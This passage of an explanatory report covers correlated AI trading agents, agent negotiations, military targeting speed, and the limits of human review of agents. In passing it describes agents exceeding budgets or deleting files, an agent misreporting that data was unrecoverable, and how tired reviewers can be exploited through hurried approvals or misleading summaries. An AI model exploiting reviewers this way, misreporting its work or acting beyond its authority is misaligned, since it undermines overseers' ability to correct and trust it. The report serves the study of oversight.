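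Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the industry and suggested that the rapid trading between high-frequency firms might be a distraction. Even if that trading mattered less than the regulators thought, the sudden withdrawal of buyers shows how separate firms' reasonable precautions can reinforce one another.

An advisory committee praised the five-second pause but warned that it might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Buyers had good reason to return in 2010 because the companies' value had barely changed, but after a real disaster they would need time to work out a new price.

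### Similar agents acting alike

The programs of 2010 followed different rules that happened to reinforce one another. AI agents could cause a crash more simply, by all reaching the same conclusion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress. In June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that agents responding identically could cause a "market meltdown", according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank had by then begun to simulate such risks.

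Some of these agents already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite the broker Robinhood's count of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The count doesn't show how much money the agents control or how many of them run on the same model.

A large crowd of traders usually makes fewer wild moves than one trader because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors that the traders share do not cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. They first remove the part of each agent's action that pushes the price towards its true value. For the rest, with *N* for the number of agents, *v* for the variance of one agent's actions (a measure of how much they vary) and *r* for the average correlation between agents:

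variance of the average action = (1 − *r*) × *v* / *N* + *r* × *v*

As more agents join, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for a very large group. A hundred independent agents would have a variance of about 0.0002, but with the measured correlation it would be about 0.0101. Adding agents therefore removes only about half of the original variance.

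To measure the correlation, the team gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in price, recent trends and analysts' opinions. More capable models acted more alike. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike two models acted, so buying agents from several suppliers might add less variety than a firm expects. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

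Acting alike can help a market when agents have good information. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. The more copies there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. If every agent correctly judges that a share is underpriced, they all buy it, and the price corrects faster.

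The same agreement made pricing less accurate when the information was bad. In a further test, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower estimate. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The misleading comments reduced the share of orders that moved the price in the right direction from 100% to 68% for one model, 54% for another and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Greater capability gave no protection in this test, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

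Real traders rarely all read the same eight comments, and some know more than others. The simulated agents also started with identical portfolios, so they ran short of cash or shares at similar times, which by itself made them act alike. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets could dampen or worsen the effect.

Wang and Saxena studied how such agents would affect a crash that had already started. They measured how language models trade one position and then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. In a simulated crash about as large as the one in 2010, adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. A model that holds its shares or buys when they are cheap wouldn't add to the selling in the same way.

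Other experiments suggest the opposite. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes work by the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. People often copy others because they fear missing something, and an agent that relies on its own analysis could help stop a panic.

The two findings can both be true. Herding means copying others, but similar agents can act alike without watching each other. If 400 agents ignore the crowd but read the same news and interpret it the same way, they will still sell together. Ignoring the crowd helps only if the agents have different information or reason differently.

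Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger in a live market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded how agents at different firms affected one another. Gong argues that the risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how directly their decisions lead to trades and how well supervisors can see them. For example, a thousand copies of a highly capable model that only write reports for human traders may be less dangerous than a thousand mediocre models that can sell immediately.

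### When agents bargain with each other

Most firms will deal with other firms' agents when buying supplies long before they let an agent of their own trade shares. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). If a supplier uses an agent too, the two can exchange dozens of offers before anyone at either company reads the first one. The result depends partly on which side has the better model.

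Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew what the product had cost the seller. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. To compare the models fairly, the team first had the strong model DeepSeek-R1 play both sides, then replaced it on one side with a weaker model.

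In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded real belongings on the company's Slack without asking for approval. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel rounds, each person had an even chance of getting the strong model Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

| Experiment | Who had the weaker model | Estimated disadvantage |
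|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Seller | Received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case |
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyer | Paid about 2% more |
| Anthropic | Seller | Received $2.68 less per item |
| Anthropic | Buyer | Paid $2.45 more per item |

The average item in Anthropic's market sold for about $20, so using the weaker model cost a buyer or seller around 12% or 13% of the price. Zhu and colleagues' 9.5% is a difference in prices paid, though they describe it as lost earnings. A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a shop pays $75 for a product that a strong agent would sell for $94, selling it for 14% less, about $81, cuts the profit from $19 to $6.

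Anthropic's employees mostly didn't notice when a weaker model had represented them. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed round and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A buyer sees the price but usually doesn't see what another agent would have paid, so customers may be slow to abandon a poor agent.

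Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Aggressive sellers got higher prices mainly because they had asked for more to begin with, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. But the participants were colleagues trading small things, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that better models are worth having.

Weak bargaining was only one of the problems. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the agents also made these errors:

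- Some bought products their users couldn't afford. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, broke its budget in nearly 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in under 2%.
- Some sellers' agents agreed to prices below cost, again most often when they ran on the small model.
- Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard.
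- Some went on asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the limit of 30 rounds.

These models are old by late 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but they can still misjudge what a user wants. One Anthropic employee went to collect his purchases and found that Claude had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Agents can also make poor choices when a market has many sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and builders, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some models came close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and often worse still when the search returned more results.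 When the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Part of the reason was that the agents tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better food. Its competitors then have to answer sooner too, and customers get nothing they wanted from the added speed.

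This race would be easy to avoid. Customers rarely need a restaurant within two seconds, so an agent could wait for several offers and compare them. The agents in the experiment also couldn't learn from bad meals, because the market had no history. A customer might change the instructions of an agent that keeps choosing poor restaurants, though judging by the employees in Anthropic's market, people don't always notice.

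Repeated bargaining can also turn into an arms race. Ross and colleagues give the example of American medical billing, where hospitals can use AI to describe treatments in the way that earns the most, and insurers can use AI to find reasons not to pay. If hospitals' agents start to exploit an unclear rule, insurers' agents may learn to reject more such claims. Hospitals then have a reason to add more documentation to every claim, including honest ones. Both agents may get better at their jobs while the cost of settling a bill rises. Ross and colleagues offer this as a possible application of their theory and did not test it.

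Agents could also harm customers by co-operating. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents might collude. Two sellers' agents that react to each other's prices within seconds might learn that a price cut never wins customers for long, because the rival matches it immediately. Both could then keep prices high without exchanging a message.

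### Military speed and escalation

During the 2010 flash crash, an exchange was able to pause trading for five seconds, and the worst trades could be cancelled that evening. Opposing armed forces have neither safeguard, because no institution between them can pause both sides and a missile strike cannot be undone.

A military attack follows a decision cycle much like that of a licence application. Staff look for targets, check what they are, choose a weapon, get approval, strike and assess the damage. AI tools mainly speed up the early steps by searching satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets and suggesting which unit could attack each one. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built with the company Palantir. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that a US Army unit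 using it in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The unit's goal was to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds and that people still made the final decisions about what to strike. These accounts describe how much faster staff can work, but not whether they choose targets more accurately.

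According to one argument, speed causes escalation because each side fears acting too late. If one side believes that the other can find and destroy its missiles within minutes, it has less time to check whether a warning is real. It may give local commanders advance permission to fire, or let software respond to certain signals by itself. The other side sees these preparations, can't tell whether they are defensive, and shortens its own response time. As in the flash crash, each side reacts to the other's precautions, so the danger can increase even if neither wants a war.

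Most of the evidence for this comes from games. In a war game that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. One of the models, GPT-5.2, was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Real leaders would presumably be more careful than software playing a game, but the effect of the deadline is a reason not to use such models for advice when time is short.

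Faster and better information can also prevent a war. In November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A system that gathers independent evidence in seconds would help an officer in either situation.

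A semi-autonomous agent could also correct people who misread good information under stress. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computers recorded it climbing. An agent that compared the crew's reports with the ship's data might have pointed out the contradiction before the captain fired.

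Whether AI makes such mistakes rarer depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. Suppose a warning leaves 15 minutes to decide, and the analysis takes ten. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the commander has 14 minutes instead of five to question the result and call the other side. But if the armed forces then plan to fire after six minutes, the commander still has only five. The extra evidence must also be independent. Two systems that use similar models and the same faulty satellite data may produce the same error, and a commander could mistake the matching results for confirmation.

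## How well people can review decisions made at machine speed

A commander with 14 minutes for one decision has more time than most people who check an agent's work. A reviewer in a benefits office or a bank may have to review thousands of decisions in a day. Many governments and companies still rely on human review as their main safeguard against an agent's mistakes.

### What review requires

A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. The difference matters most when that person does nothing. If a licensing officer goes home ill, an agent that needs her approval stops issuing licences, but one that she only watches keeps issuing them. If she starts approving files without reading them, the unchanged software still requires her approval but gives no more protection than if she were only watching.

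Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents accidents; in the debate on autonomous weapons, they authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, they give feedback that improves the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may now be doing all three while also trying to finish the work they wanted the agent for.

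A signature doesn't show that anybody reviewed the decision. A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer has:

- **information**, meaning the facts of the case and what the proposed action would do
- **competence**, or enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a wrong answer
- **authority** to reject or change the decision without suffering for it
- **time** to use the other three.

European data-protection regulators similarly count a person's involvement only if that person considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

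A review can be useless if just one of the four is missing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds 31 in which the approval prompt told the user too little. For example, a coding agent may ask permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, so even an expert with plenty of time couldn't judge it from the prompt alone.

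### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an office's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and five officers each have 6.5 working hours to review them. If they look at everything, the time for each decision is:

5 × 6.5 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 11.7 seconds

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and five officers each spend six and a half hours a day reviewing them. To review every decision, they would have about 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open a file. If they take five minutes per decision, they can check 390 a day. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 100 errors a day, and a random sample of 390 decisions will contain about four of them. Checking every decision for five minutes would require 129 officers.

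Officers also miss some of the errors in front of them:

errors caught = errors made × share of decisions reviewed × chance of noticing an error

By this formula, hurried review can catch more errors than careful review. If officers who spend five minutes on each decision notice 90% of the errors in the decisions they review, they catch 3.5 a day. Officers who skim all 10,000 decisions catch more than that if they notice just 4% of the errors.

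The careful check helps the office assess the agent, but it gives most individual applicants little protection. Four errors in 390 decisions suggest that the agent's error rate is about 1%, and probably between 0.3% and 2.6%. If all four have the same cause, the office can fix the agent and prevent future errors. But the check doesn't help the other 96 people who got wrong decisions that day unless the office goes back through its old files.

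*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. This can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. For example, an office with 11.7 seconds per decision could still have an officer's signature on every file.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents in real use. It analysed millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval.

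| Measure | Earlier, or for newer users | Later, or for experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest runs (the 99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, for users with 750 sessions |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |

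A run lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The typical run lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The longest runs became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly.

Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

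People could supervise an agent better if they no longer had to click through dozens of harmless requests, because they could pay attention to where the work is heading. A beginner who approves every step might never notice that the steps lead to the wrong result. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

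But interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. The most common reason users interrupted, in 32% of cases, was to give Claude missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can also come too late, because the agent may have deleted a file before the user reads what it is doing. Experienced users may have interrupted more often because they gave Claude harder work. They had also kept using the product for hundreds of sessions, so they may have differed from the average beginner from the start.

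On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can ask only about problems it recognises, and the study doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

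Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions either group of users stopped, so the study can't show which group supervised better. Programmers can also run tests on the result and restore an earlier version, which a benefits officer can't do. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may be slower or look different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Approval fatigue

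Newer data suggests that approving each action protected users less than it seemed to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe, so the 97% rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether users review requests carefully, somebody has to show them an action they should refuse.

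Anthropic paid a research vendor to test how well 1,053 professional testers reviewed permission requests. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

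The testers had no work of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer and writer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead people to click "OK" without thinking. But he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and points out that the automatic check still missed 11%.

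People did much better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In one group, 34 participants decided on an agent's actions one at a time, and each saw seven actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 40.3% of these and so stopped about 60%. People who wrote rules for the agent in advance stopped fewer, by 25 percentage points in the initial sample. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of bad action, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't be attributed to any one cause, but it does show that the lower figure isn't a fixed limit of human attention.

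If reviewers tire, asking them for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two programs that decide which of an agent's actions need approval. One sends the reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer approves a malicious action out of habit.

For a rough calculation based on Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous commands in a long session, and the reviewer stops 17% of those in the first 50 requests and 5% of later ones.

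| Program | Requests in the session | Dangerous commands among them | Commands the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 | 6 | 6 × 0.17 = 1.0 |
| Cautious | 300, with the dangerous ones spread evenly | 10 | 1.7 × 0.17 + 8.3 × 0.05 = 0.7 |

The selective program lets four of the ten dangerous commands through without asking, but the reviewer still stops more of them than with the cautious program. If the selective program asked about only four of the ten, it would do slightly worse than the cautious one. At these rates, at least nine of the ten dangerous commands go through with either program.

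Users often respond to constant permission requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled, according to Anthropic. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Otherwise, the user would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Attackers can also wear a reviewer down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary, as described in Google DeepMind work cited in the *Singapore Consensus*.

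### Automation bias

Even an alert reviewer may trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and some without. All of them had reliable gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, only 59% of the students who had it responded, compared with 97% of those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65% followed it.

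Experience makes professionals less likely to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
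|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well. An employer who looked only at those cases couldn't have told which reviewers would catch a mistake.

People who oversee algorithmic advice must also know when to ignore it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. As agents improve, a reviewer who can overrule them may therefore lower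 the average quality of decisions, even if they prevent some serious errors.

Reviewers can catch a machine's errors when they have information of their own. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could read the report itself, whereas an officer who sees only an agent's summary has no independent way to notice an error.

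### Whether reviewing wears out the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. When a machine does the routine work, the person in charge gets less practice and understands less of what is happening. The machine then hands over the unusual cases, which need the most skill.

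They cite indirect evidence from a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay isn't the same as overseeing an agent. Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI for other examinations. Doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

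Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make agents worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and trains a model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. People would then scrutinise its work even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Changes to software and working practices may help people review an agent's decisions. Reviewers can write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence their first judgement. An office can limit the length of shifts, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. It can also stop rewarding staff for the number of files they close, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it.

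One remedy, planting files with known errors, would supply the missing number in the formula for errors caught, which is the chance that officers notice an error. If a manager secretly adds 20 such files to the 390 that officers check each day, and the officers notice ten, that chance is probably around 50%. Checking the extra files takes about 5% of the officers' time, and a few weeks of testing would give a fairly precise figure. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results against staff. Officers who fear this might also reject good decisions to be safe.

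### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna had a system in which doctors reviewed claims in name only, long before there were agents built on language models. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in a March 2023 investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. PxDx, a fairly simple program, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the program marked the claim for denial and sent it to a Cigna doctor.

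Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Company records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is roughly 90 doctors reading for 6.5 hours every working day of those two months.

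The doctors presumably had the medical knowledge to judge the claims, but by this account they had neither the information nor the time. The company also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many such cases they had handled. A former Cigna medical director who reviewed other kinds of cases said managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job, according to an account republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP.

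Speed changed which claims Cigna rejected. A normal medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so it had been cheaper to pay them. Once a denial cost almost nothing, Cigna could refuse them too. It added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million.

Appeals were a weak check because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to file them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna upheld its denial, partly because he had no earlier record of the deficiency, but an outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

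Cigna told a federal court in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, that the system speeds up the approval of valid claims, and that doctors review the diagnosis code, the procedure and the relevant policy before they sign. Many of the denials may have been correct under the company's rules, but in those cases the matching program's result was already correct and the doctor's signature added little.

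After the article appeared, state and federal regulators examined the system, and a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. This figure doesn't show that 80% of PxDx denials were wrong, because those refusals were a different kind of decision and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

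Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge rejected their main claim, for the benefits themselves (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). But he let some of them continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of Cigna's duty to its members. According to Courthouse News, he did so because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed.

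By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides then asked the court to let them argue until March 2027 about whether the patients can sue as a group. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials in the company's records. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

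### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that a requirement for human review can do harm by itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with the evidence on what people can do. His argument runs as follows:

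1. A government wants to use an algorithm that critics consider unreliable or unfair.
2. A policy allows it to do so if a person oversees the algorithm or makes the final decision.
3. People can't reliably find the algorithm's mistakes, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right.
4. The algorithm therefore continues to do harm, but the policy has made its use look safe.
5. When the harm comes to light, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who signed.

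Bail decisions in Kentucky show how overruling can go wrong. Judges there received a risk score and a recommendation they could overrule. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation of release without money bail for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Green would make the agency justify the algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. For Cigna's system, a short trial with planted errors might have settled whether doctors could detect a wrong denial in 1.2 seconds. (Green's proposal covers only governments, so it wouldn't have applied to Cigna.)

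The third step is the most open to dispute. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did catch errors, so human oversight can work under good conditions. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with such evidence could use human oversight. But a supplier may replace an agent's model several times a year, and evidence about how people oversee one model may not hold for the next. The proposal could also keep a slow and unfair manual process in place while an agency collects its evidence.

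### The dispute among US officials

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reports. He wants agents to do the work and then report back to staff.

Under Rojas's conditions, agents should have a narrow role and as few permissions as possible. They should run without a person only if the agency has a good process for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between its own systems and the outside. The agency should also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

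Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop at the same event. He considers AI already a real threat to government security. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands over the gun remains responsible for what happens. Officials from other agencies put more emphasis on controls around the software. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, use only models they believe they can trust, and they monitor those models continuously.

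Few agencies could hire 129 officers to check the work of one agent, which supports Rojas's point about cost. But an agency without enough staff to approve actions may also lack the staff to read the agents' reports and respond to alarms. The reports can also be wrong, as when Replit's coding agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore his data. Rojas works in IT security, and his conditions mostly concern networks and access, so they would do little to protect a family that loses its food aid because an agent misread a payslip.

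Phogat's comparison is an argument about responsibility, and an agency remains responsible whether or not somebody clicks "approve". The comparison doesn't show that the click prevents harm, and at 11.7 seconds per decision, the click might mainly give the agency somebody to blame.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if an agency reviews some decisions more closely than others. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its service for developers were irreversible. If the same share applied to an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, five officers could spend 24 minutes on each of the 80 irreversible ones and rely on monitoring and spot checks for the others. The share would probably be higher in a benefits office, where a wrongly stopped payment is easy to restart but the family may already have missed the rent.

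## Setting limits in advance, adding delay, stopping and undoing

An office whose agent makes 10,000 decisions a day has to let most of them take effect before anybody reads them. The office can still control the agent by setting limits before it starts, delaying some of its actions, stopping it when something goes wrong, and undoing what it has done.

### Limits in advance: the Secretary Agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Secretary Agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her messages, writes routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every item, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save her.

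She also can't judge the agent by its individual decisions, because each may be reasonable. A student asks for a meeting at short notice, and the agent declines because a journalist already has the slot. After a week, most of the people it has turned away might be students, although supervising them is a central part of her job. The agent could also send an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen researchers, with a good reason each time, and so spread confidential work much further than she would have allowed.

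Baum and colleagues' answer is anticipatory oversight, in which people exercise control before the agent acts. The group leader writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the Secretary Agent, it might include entries like these:

| Part of the agenda | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages within a day |
| Boundaries of authority | Decline unsolicited media requests; never send out unpublished work |
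| Considerations | Supervising students matters even when they ask late |
| Escalation conditions | Ask her before refusing the same student twice, or when a request is of an unfamiliar kind |

The considerations cover cases that the rules don't settle. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited media requests, but the journalist might be an old collaborator. An escalation condition is a rule for when the agent must stop and refer a matter to a person. It can also apply to a pattern, such as a week with unusually many refusals.

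Afterwards, the group leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may realise only after seeing a week of refusals that she needed to write down that students come first. Baum and colleagues expect some of these reviews to happen after a single working session and others after months.

This kind of control hardly slows the agent between escalations. If it handles 300 items a day and refers 2% of them to her, six items a day wait until she is free. She also needs time to write the agenda and read the records, and Baum and colleagues warn that the arrangement will fail if nobody gives her that time.

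An agenda can also fail because it leaves out something important, the software doesn't translate it into a form the agent can use, or the agent doesn't follow it. Baum and colleagues conclude that an operator that can't meet the conditions for effective oversight of a high-risk agent should postpone using it.

Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that all this creates an illusion of control. The group leader could write a good agenda that the agent ignores and schedule a monthly review that she only skims. They accept that their framework doesn't prevent this, but they think it makes the illusion easier to detect.

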